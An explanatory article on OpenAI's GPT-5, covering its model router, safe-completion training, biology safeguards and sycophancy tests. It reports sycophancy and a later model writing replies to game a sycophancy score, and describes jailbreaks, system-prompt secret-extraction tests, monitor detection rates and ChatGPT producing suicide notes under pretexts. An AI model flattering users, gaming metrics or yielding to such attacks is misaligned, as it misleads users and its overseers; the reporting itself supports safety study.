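# GPT-5, OpenAI's routed system of August 2025, and its safety claims

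## The GPT-5 family and the router that chose between its models

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and used it to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI promised one system for all its users, safer and more honest answers, and "a significant leap in intelligence" over its earlier models. Many people outside the company saw the launch as evidence of how fast AI was advancing.

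OpenAI meant the single system to replace a cluttered menu. By mid-2025 a paying user of ChatGPT could pick from about half a dozen models. GPT-4o, the default, was quick. The models o3 and o4-mini took longer but did better on hard problems. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1, partly for "simpler, everyday coding needs", and in June it added o3-pro, for questions where, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, "waiting a few minutes is worth the tradeoff". The menu also included GPT-4.5. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

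The named models were either ordinary chat models or reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The text a reasoning model produces before its answer is called its chain of thought. Generating it takes time and computing power, so a company might not want to use a reasoning model for a simple request, such as writing a birthday message.

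Most public detail on GPT-5's makeup comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published at release.

### The models and their predecessors

OpenAI named a predecessor for each GPT-5 model, and its safety tests mostly compare the new model with the older one. The most important GPT-5 models are GPT-5 main, the fast model that answered most ChatGPT messages, and GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning model for harder questions.

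| Model | Successor to | Role at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main | GPT-4o | Fast answers to most ChatGPT messages |
| GPT-5 main mini | GPT-4o-mini | Stand-in for GPT-5 main at the usage limit |
| GPT-5 thinking | o3 | Reasoning on harder questions |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini | Stand-in for GPT-5 thinking at the usage limit |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers |
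| GPT-5 thinking pro | o3-pro | GPT-5 thinking with extra computation, for the dearer plans |

GPT-5 thinking pro is GPT-5 thinking in a setting that uses more computation on a question by working along several lines in parallel. OpenAI found that outside experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5 thinking 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 real-world prompts. Because the underlying model is the same, the company treated the safety results for GPT-5 thinking as strong proxies and repeated only the biology tests with the parallel setting.

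The names later shifted. ChatGPT's menus offered the fast model first as "Fast" and then as "Instant".

### How the router worked

ChatGPT's router decided which GPT-5 model answered a message when the user left the menu on "GPT-5". According to OpenAI, it based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and the user's explicit intent. A phrase like "think hard about this" counted as explicit intent and made the router more likely to choose GPT-5 thinking. Paying users could also skip the router by selecting GPT-5 thinking. Once users reached their plan's usage limit, a mini version of each model handled further messages.

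OpenAI kept training the router on what happened after it chose a model. The company names three signals: users switching models, how often people prefer one response to another, and measured correctness. If a user gets a quick answer and then asks the reasoning model the same question, that is evidence that the router's first choice was wrong. OpenAI does not explain how it measured correctness. The signals can also conflict. People may well prefer a fast answer to a slower, more accurate one, and a router that learns from preference will then learn to use the reasoning model less.

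Developers bypassed the router. They used the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models, and chose GPT-5 thinking or its mini or nano version by name. A researcher who tested "GPT-5" through the API was therefore testing something different from what most people used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI disclosed little else about the design. The launch post and the system card describe it in the same few sentences, and neither specifies what kind of model the router is, how it weighs its inputs, or how often it sends a hard question to the fast model. Safety is not among the four inputs or the three training signals OpenAI named, although the company may have used other signals. OpenAI also described the arrangement as temporary and planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future".

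### Why routing mattered for safety

The system card scores each model separately, but ChatGPT users got whichever model the router picked. ChatGPT's safety therefore depended on how often the router picked each model, because their scores differed a good deal.

The clearest case is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for forbidden content, ran them through each model, and had other language models grade the answers against its policies. Each score is the share of answers that the graders did not find unsafe.

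| Type of prompt | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime and other illicit requests | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Violence | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Sexual content | 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

GPT-5 thinking did better than o3 in all four rows. GPT-5 main did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of them, though OpenAI describes the two as close to parity. ChatGPT presented GPT-5 main and GPT-5 thinking under one name, but on crime prompts GPT-5 main failed 6.6% of the time and GPT-5 thinking 0.5%, a thirteenfold difference.

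Suppose now that the router sends a share *p* of these crime prompts to GPT-5 thinking and the rest to GPT-5 main. The share of safe answers from the whole system is

*p* × 99.5% + (1 − *p*) × 93.4%.

With *p* at 7%, that comes to about 93.8%. The 7% is illustrative. It is the share of free users that Altman said, shortly after launch, were using reasoning, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats it. The share for hostile prompts could be quite different. With *p* at 24%, Altman's figure for Plus subscribers, the result is 94.9%. To match o3's 98.5%, the router would have had to send about 84% of hostile prompts to the reasoning model.

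The comparison with the old system is less favorable to OpenAI, because on these assumptions GPT-5 made hardly any difference to free users on this test, however well GPT-5 thinking did. Before the launch, under 1% of free use involved a reasoning model, so free users were almost always using GPT-4o and their ChatGPT would have scored about 93.7% on the same prompts. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, since scores against known jailbreaks are better for comparing models than for predicting how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The score's dependence on *p* matters more, and OpenAI has not published *p*.

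OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content in a harder test built from long conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's researchers read the exploitative outputs by hand and judged that they broke policy but were of low severity. They also noted that o4-mini did about as badly on hate speech. Three smaller declines, in non-violent hate, threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors, were not statistically significant. GPT-5 main improved significantly on requests for help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing.

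In a separate regression, GPT-5 main did worse than its predecessor on tests of whose instructions it obeys when they conflict, and OpenAI promised a fix. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages (standing instructions) above instructions from outside developers, and both above what the user types. In the tests, users try to extract a secret from the system message, or to make the model output "access granted" when the system message forbids it.

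The outside attack testing described in the card doesn't fill the gap. Some of it took place inside the finished ChatGPT product, but the campaigns were meant to assess GPT-5 thinking, and most people's messages never reached that model.

### The launch and the return of GPT-4o

Users complained of erratic answers during the router's first week, and OpenAI said that it had fixed buggy routing, Fortune (2025) reported on 12 August. Anand Chowdhary, a co-founder of the sales software company FirstQuadrant, told the magazine, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm it. Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests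 to cheap models, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI had also cut paying customers' quota of reasoning requests at launch, which probably added to the suspicion.

The louder complaint was that OpenAI removed GPT-4o, along with the other older models, from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest single complaint in a discussion that OpenAI's team held with users on Reddit. Many users had grown used to GPT-4o's manner, including its flattery, which OpenAI had been trying to train out, and they found GPT-5 cold. They cared which model answered them, whereas the single system for everyone rested on the assumption that people only wanted the best available answer.

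OpenAI relented within days of the launch and began restoring older models. It first made GPT-4o available through a setting, then returned it to the menu for all paying users on 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The same update split GPT-5 into "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and raised the Plus plan's limit for GPT-5 thinking to 3,000 messages a week. A toggle brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, so five days after the launch paying users had more options than before it. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

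### Routing for sensitive conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced another use for the router. It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to get round them, which is consistent with the jailbreak scores.

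This meant that people who had fought to get GPT-4o back could be switched to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that the system switched message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI routed conversations with users in distress to the reasoning model only briefly. On 3 October it updated the fast model to respond better to these users, said the update made it as good as GPT-5 thinking in such conversations, and began routing them to the fast model because it answered more quickly.

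### The end of automatic routing

GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 as the default in November 2025 and kept the router. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, it switched off automatic routing for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice".

WIRED, which broke the story, reported other reasons from a source familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer and many users would not wait. Cost is the other likely motive, since the router had raised reasoning use from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the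 standard chat experience, and that it might bring routing back for free users once the technology improved.

The reported fall in daily users rests on one unnamed source, and although The Decoder and Gizmodo both point to cost as a motive, neither quotes OpenAI saying so. Still, free users' use of the expensive model rose more than sevenfold, which is a large expense for OpenAI. Both motives could apply, since a slow answer can cost more to produce and also drive the user away. It seems hard to argue that OpenAI removed the router for free users to give them more choice, because they could already ask for more thinking under the old arrangement.

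The change also ended the special routing of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on its safety benchmarks. That may be right, but it meant that OpenAI relied entirely on the fast model for these users, and the fast model had the weaker scores in the original system.

OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its release, along with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. By then GPT-5.2 was the most popular choice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI had announced GPT-5's retirement three months ahead, but it gave GPT-4o users fifteen days. That is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", especially as OpenAI later gave o3 users ninety days. The February change did not affect the API, and a mini version of GPT-5 stayed in ChatGPT until April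 as the fallback for users who hit their limits.

Routing for paying users lasted somewhat longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu, and on 14 September it ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI said in October that asking ChatGPT to "think harder", which had once steered the router, no longer changes the level of thinking on those plans.

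The merger into a single model has largely happened, though the user now makes the choice that the router used to make. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with levels from Instant to Extra High. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, serves every level. Free users have a "Think" button that runs on the same model as their quick answers. When OpenAI introduced the slider in August, it wanted the higher settings to feel like the same model taking more time. Some automatic switching remains. ChatGPT can still change models for safety reasons on Plus and Pro, business customers have a setting that adds thinking automatically, and OpenAI still gives some administrators at large companies and universities routing controls.

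## Safe completions and the safeguards on biological information

OpenAI's promise of safer answers rested mainly on a new way of training models to handle risky requests. It had trained earlier models to decide from the user's message whether to help or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to consider whether the answer itself would be safe, and to help as far as the safety policy allows. OpenAI calls the result a safe completion. The change matters most for dual-use requests, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Many questions about biology and cybersecurity are dual-use.

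### The fault in refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff, illustrates the problem with a question about fireworks. In one version, a user asks o3 in dry, technical language for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and o3 answers in full, with figures and a parts list. In a second version, the user requests the same facts but first asks how to light the charge from a distance. o3 classifies this request in its chain of thought as help with an explosive or incendiary device, and refuses in one sentence.

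The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to look for bad intent in the prompt, so its answer depended on phrasing. Someone planning harm can get an answer by learning to sound like an engineer, and an honest hobbyist can be refused for wording the question clumsily.

GPT-5 declined to give figures even when the question was worded technically. It explained why, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A working pyrotechnician would get less from this than from o3's answer. Yuan and colleagues don't print GPT-5's response to the blunter wording, so the example shows that GPT-5 was more cautious than o3 but not that it was more consistent.

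### How safe-completion training works

The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about written safety rules before answering. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To make an example, OpenAI adds the relevant rules to a prompt and has a reasoning model consult them before it answers. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the rules.

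In the older method, the reasoning model had to choose between complying and refusing. For safe completions it chooses among three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it;
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

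In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

Reinforcement learning follows. Two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

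An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a mild or borderline violation falls in between. The model can score on helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The made-up scores below show how the formula treats three possible answers to a dangerous dual-use request.

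| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The dangerous answer and the bare refusal receive almost the same reward. General guidance receives about six times as much, so training pushes the model away from both extremes.

The result depends heavily on the safety grader, though. If the grader scores the full answer as a mild violation, with 0.7 for safety, the reward is 0.665, which is higher than the reward for the guidance. With these numbers, the full answer gets the higher reward whenever its safety score is above about 0.63. Training can therefore still favor a mild violation, although a severe one gets no reward however helpful it is.

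OpenAI also changed the policy that the graders apply to illicit behavior. Previously, a model had to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or any prompt that closely resembled one. Under the new test, "meaningful facilitation", an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. For instance, a model may describe well-known car theft methods in broad terms, but may not give a usable plan.

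Intent still matters, but only when the user states a clear aim to cause harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. A user who hides the same aim can still get that information, so the policy's safety depends on correctly judging what information is general enough to be harmless.

### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which OpenAI trained identically except that one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the controlled comparison isolates the effect of safe-completion training.

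The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behavior. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones. Much of the 10-point gain on malicious prompts therefore probably comes from other differences between o3 and GPT-5 thinking. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better. That is also possible, and their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

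In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, and a separate grading of severity supports this, since the unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. One might also expect some extra minor failures from a reward that only partly penalizes mild violations.

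On malicious prompts, the helpfulness score rose by more than a full point in the controlled pair. This gain is less impressive because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition and gives credit for safety advice or alternatives. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small.

For biology, the researchers used 620 prompts, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5 thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3.

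Automated graders that apply OpenAI's policy could make the same mistakes as the graders used in training, so human review is a useful additional check. Three to five outside reviewers, who did not see the policy, compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
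| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The paper's best evidence for the new training method is that the helpfulness gap is nearly as wide in the controlled pair as in the production pair. The method therefore probably accounts for most of GPT-5 thinking's advantage in helpfulness.

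OpenAI recruited 25 testers with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and policing to ask the models for help planning violent attacks. In blind comparisons, the testers rated GPT-5 thinking safer than o3 65% of the time. OpenAI attributed this to the amount of detail in the answers and to safe-completion training.

OpenAI has published less evidence about safe completions in its fast model, GPT-5 main. OpenAI says in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its blog post about the paper, that it used the method for both its chat and reasoning models, but the published comparison includes only GPT-5 thinking. The system card credits safe completions for GPT-5 main's better handling of requests about wrongdoing, without a controlled test to support this.

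### The biology and cybersecurity ratings

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards for models rated "High". In biology, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI rated GPT-5 thinking "High" as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but judged that it was close and wanted to be ready for more capable updates.

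Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert's 22.1% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but all fell short of the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. GPT-5 thinking beat o3 by one percentage point on a newer troubleshooting test, while o3 still scored higher on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, also found GPT-5 thinking and o3 about equal. GPT-5 thinking scored 41.4% on its virology test and o3 scored 42.0%, against 22.6% for human experts. Results were also about equal for the helpful-only models, which are versions without safety training that testers use to measure what a model could do if it never refused. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer and more autonomous tasks.

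OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 without treating it as "High". Shortly before GPT-5, the company used that rating in biology for the first time, for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web. Since GPT-5 thinking was hardly more capable than o3 on these tests, the new rating seems to reflect greater caution at OpenAI more than a jump in capability.

OpenAI did not rate GPT-5 "High" for cybersecurity. GPT-5 thinking could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Its mini version completed one of the easier ones, in 2 of 30 attempts. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, tested GPT-5 thinking on the company's own challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It did better than o3, but Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

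This reassurance soon stopped applying to later models. On 1 September 2026, less than thirteen months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

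### The layers of protection

As a first biology safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology. On difficult prompts written by testers with biology PhDs, the model's answers were safe 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3.

Automated monitors are meant to catch the rest. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a reasoning model decides whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI also uses software and human reviewers to look for suspicious accounts, and it can ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. GPT-5 thinking was the first model with a "High" biology rating that OpenAI sold through its API, so the company added a way for developers to tell it which user had sent a request.

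The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a test set of deliberately hard cases, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose to accept false alarms to catch more of the dangerous material. The false alarms affect legitimate biologists, whom safe completions should have spared from needless refusals. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version that would still block help with weapons.

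OpenAI said these monitors covered GPT-5 thinking and its mini version, but did not list GPT-5 main. The protection applied to a biology question in ChatGPT may therefore have depended on which model the router chose, although GPT-5 main was presumably less capable of giving dangerous help.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested GPT-5 thinking's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and its safeguards. The system card gives no capability scores from either. The UK institute had unusually deep access, including to the monitors' design and chains of thought, which let it test the safeguards harder than an ordinary attacker could. Outside testers found weaknesses, some of which OpenAI was still fixing when it published the card.

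A later case shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with its biology monitors switched off, rarely refused requests in one misuse test, although earlier models had refused such requests even without the monitors. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the monitors made up for the lapse in training.

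### Tests of harmful answers after release

The most critical outside test of GPT-5's answers came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, in October 2025. It sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. CCDH found that GPT-5 often put its warnings beside the harmful content, and it accused OpenAI of trading safety for engagement.

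The difference in harmful answers is weak evidence on its own. If the two models were equally safe and the answers were independent, a gap of at least eleven would still occur about one time in six. The difference in encouragement is far too large to be chance. It is also roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's training, which rewards a model for following a partial answer with an offer of other help. That offer is useful when the question is about fireworks, but with a suicidal teenager it depends on what is offered, since helping them find a counselor and helping them plan further both keep the conversation going.

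Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reported OpenAI's reply that CCDH had tested the model through the API, not ChatGPT, and before OpenAI made changes in early October. The API objection has some merit, since most ChatGPT users got GPT-5 main rather than the reasoning models OpenAI listed for the API.

But CCDH had also tested ChatGPT directly. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations on 16 September in which CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and gave instructions for a very low-calorie diet. The researchers sometimes said the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT typically promised to keep its answer safe or educational, then supplied the harmful content framed that way. Safe completions were supposed to make pretexts less effective by judging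 the output, and these conversations look like failures to do so. They can't show how often such failures happened, because CCDH held only two conversations and had no GPT-4o comparison.

More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with its GPT-5 update of 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%. That figure is OpenAI's own, and a reduction that large implies that the model released in August had a lot of room for improvement.

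CCDH blamed the training method, arguing that safe completions prevent less harm than refusals did, and urged EU regulators to step in, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Its test can't establish that the training method is to blame, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much besides their safety training. The problem also predates GPT-5. In a study shortly before the launch, CCDH classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

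But OpenAI's experiments don't refute CCDH either. Yuan and colleagues grouped their prompts into illicit behavior, sexual content, hate and sensitive information, with no category for self-harm or eating disorders. Safe completions may work well for a question about explosives, where the model can leave out the dangerous technical detail, and badly for a request for a suicide note, where a vaguer or fictional version may do the same damage.

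### Safe completions in later models

OpenAI kept using safe completions after GPT-5. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as GPT-5's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, has a chapter on safe completions, with separate parts on users under 18 and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The October cards for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra also have sections on safe completions.

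The parts on minors and agents go beyond the 2025 paper, which dealt with single answers and did not separate users by age. OpenAI reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is better at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper from outside OpenAI, proposes using steering, a technique that adjusts a model while it runs, to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. The model would still refuse the same requests, which would avoid some of the risk that CCDH saw in partial answers but lose the extra help that OpenAI's reviewers preferred.

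## Claims of less flattery, fewer false statements and less deception

OpenAI also said that GPT-5 flatters users less, makes fewer factual errors, and is more open about what it has and hasn't done. The company trained the models separately for each of these improvements.

### The sycophancy score

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It became a public problem for OpenAI after the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

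OpenAI also rewrote the system message of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, but a system message changes a model's behavior less than training does. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5 main 0.052 and GPT-5 thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5 main than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

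These results are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI had trained the models on a similar score. A grader might penalize compliments but overlook a model that subtly sides with the user in a quarrel. Training would then remove the compliments and leave the bias. OpenAI doesn't explain what the scale means, or whether it used the same grader for training and testing. The live trials show that the improvement wasn't confined to the test messages, but if the grader missed some kinds of bias, that would have affected the live results too.

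*FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, shows how a model could get a good sycophancy score without giving better answers. In its experiment, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote replies intended to score as low as possible on an existing sycophancy test. The replies passed that test, but most failed a separate measure of whether a reply validates the user to a suitable degree. They had become cold, as many users also said of GPT-5.

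### Outside tests of sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the most useful independent comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and about 6,500 statements describing problematic actions, such as lying or forging a signature. Another model judged whether each response explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

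Their main measure excludes responses that took no clear stance. By that measure, GPT-5 had hardly changed on ordinary advice, and both OpenAI models affirmed users far more often than people did. But GPT-5 took no clear stance on 92% of the problematic actions, so it is also worth calculating from the published counts what share of all its responses affirmed the user.

| Responses that affirmed the user | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Humans |
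|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, clear stances only | 90.9% | 91.3% | 39.1% |
| Advice, all responses | 39% | 19% | 12% |
| Problematic actions, clear stances only | 56.6% | 67.4% | n/a |
| Problematic actions, all responses | 4% | 15% | n/a |

As a share of all responses, GPT-5 openly affirmed problematic actions about 70% less often than GPT-4o, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But when giving ordinary advice, it openly affirmed users twice as often as GPT-4o. Affirming someone's plan isn't always sycophantic, and some responses without a clear stance may have implicitly endorsed the user by helping without comment. The study also used a GPT-4o version from November 2024, before the flattering update, while OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a much later version. Still, the results for ordinary advice don't show the drop that would be expected if sycophancy had fallen by two-thirds or more in general.

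Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on the user's opinion. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, compared with 46.6% for o4-mini. Part of this is a lack of ability, since a model may accept a false statement because it can't find the error. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't.

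OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to push this training too far. In the *Science* version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 2,405 people. Sycophantic replies made participants surer they were right and less willing to make amends, yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again. Users' demand for GPT-4o's return is consistent with these findings.

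OpenAI's later models are not clearly less sycophantic than their competitors. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. GPT-5.4 ranked in the middle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most.

### Emotional reliance and distress

At launch, OpenAI said it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency and mental distress, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. More than 70 Microsoft experts tested GPT-5 thinking, helped by software that ran almost a million hostile conversations. They judged it to be among OpenAI's safest models but concluded that it could get better at noticing and responding to some users in distress.

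OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 addressed this in the fast model. For the addendum to the system card, OpenAI ran two new tests on the August and October versions. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on delusions, psychosis and mania. These gains are larger than the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to score low.

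Clinicians found a smaller improvement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses. They found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and OpenAI estimated that the October update cut the remaining poor responses by 65%. Together these automated figures imply a fall of about 74% from GPT-4o, whereas the clinicians found a 39% fall for mental health. The clinicians rated deliberately hard conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Their estimate is still probably safer, since it doesn't depend on a grader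 that applies OpenAI's own definitions.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, 0.15% is 750,000 people.

### False statements

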